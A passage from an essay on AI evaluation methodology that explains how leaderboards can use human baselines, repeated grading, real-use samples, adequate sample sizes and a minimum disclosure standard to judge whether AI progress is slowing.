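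Its measure of reliability is highest when a model always gives the same result on a question, whether right or wrong, so a model that failed every time would score 100%. The share of tasks a model completes on every attempt is more useful. A leaderboard could show that share beside the single-run score and the share of tasks solved at least once, with the number of attempts fixed in advance.

### Human baselines and repeated grading

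Human baselines let readers compare a model's score with human performance as well as with other models' scores. They can also link an old test to a new one, since professionals' ability changes little from one year to the next. If comparable professionals succeed on 80% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones, the new tasks are about one log-odds unit harder. A model whose score falls by the same amount in log-odds has the same ability as before. Collecting these baselines is expensive. At $50 an hour, the 2,529 hours behind METR's first time horizons would cost about $126,000. Akhtar and colleagues also note that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

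For work that a program can't score, the repeated panel is the most direct remedy. Epoch's staff tests and the Remote Labor Index are the closest examples. A panel built to measure a trend would keep the tasks that models have learned to do, which Epoch dropped. It would also save every model's output and mix some old outputs in with the new ones, without telling graders which are which. If graders now reject a report they accepted last year, their standard has risen, and the organisers can correct for it.

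Artificial Analysis uses AI judges on AA-Briefcase to save money. Three models from different companies share the grading, and each rubric item always has the same judge, so a change of judge can't affect its score. But a fixed judge may eventually be weaker than the models it grades and miss the better analysis in their work.

### Samples of real use

Arena's agent ranking uses real sessions, and its recent corrections show how scores based on such sessions can hide progress. Its "Steerability" score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. As Arena explained on 30 September, a model earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and the newest models need fewer corrections. A score for recovering from command-line errors similarly ignored sessions without errors. Arena changed both scores and promised to recalculate old results with the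 new methods, which is necessary for a meaningful comparison over time.

Companies have far more of this evidence than any leaderboard. Naam wants them to compete in a "race to the top" on transparency. He says OpenAI has set the standard and Google is starting to follow it. Success rates alone would still leave the problem of staff changing what they delegate, so a useful disclosure would break the rates down by kind of work. In this invented example, agents improve by five points at each kind:

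| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 80% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Monitoring | 20% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| All tasks | | 30% | | 50% |

The overall rate rises by 20 points. With March's mix of tasks, October's rate would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 35%, so the true gain is five points. Companies could also save a random sample of March's tasks, with the files as they were then, and run every later model on it. An outside auditor would have to draw the sample, check the grading and keep customers' data confidential. Anthropic let METR examine internal data, so such access is possible, but that was a single investigation, and tracking a trend requires a series of them.

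### Where the remedies conflict

Secret questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them. For months, errors in FrontierMath's answer key made models look worse than they were, and most people had no way to notice. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by publishing each batch of questions when it retires them and giving auditors access to the ones still in use. Publication also exposes any anchors in the batch, which are questions reused across batches to keep scores comparable, so some anchors have to stay secret for years.

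Realistic tasks are expensive, which keeps samples small. If models' measured success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 140 separate tasks at each date. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size takes about 290. Repeating a few tasks many times is no substitute, because it reduces the luck in individual attempts but not in which tasks the test includes. For example, Artificial Analysis runs 40 very hard physics problems five times each. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 points if every attempt were a coin toss, but 7.9 if each model always solved half of the problems and never the rest.

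A leaderboard that covers many abilities is hard to summarise simply. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities, warns that any single index reduces a varied set of abilities to one number. It repeated its main tests on Epoch's index, Arena's ratings and Artificial Analysis's index, and its findings had the same direction on all three. A claim about a plateau should also be tested on several scales, with separate results for each kind of work.

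### A minimum standard for judging slope

A leaderboard that wants readers to judge the pace of progress should publish at least the following:

1. The kind of work it covers, and how it chose the tasks.
2. Results for models from at least three dates, run on common anchor tasks with the same tools and graders, and separately with each model's best tools.
3. The number of separate tasks and attempts, with an interval for every score and for the yearly change.
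4. The cost of each run, and the share of tasks that models complete on every attempt.
5. Every variant tested, including those that companies withdrew.
6. The known error rate of the answer key or the graders, and a human result on the same tasks.
7. Every change of method, with old scores recalculated or both versions shown. For time horizons, this should include the raw success rate at each task length.

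A leaderboard shows a plateau only if the upper end of the interval for the yearly gain is close to zero. A rise that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because a small test can produce that result even when models are improving quickly. Suppose an index used to rise by 14 points a year, and over the next six months the best score rises by one point, with an interval from −2 to +4. The yearly pace is then between −4 and +8 points, so progress has slowed but could still be running at more than half its old speed. If the best score had risen by one point over two years, with the same interval, the yearly gain would be at most two points, a seventh of the old pace.
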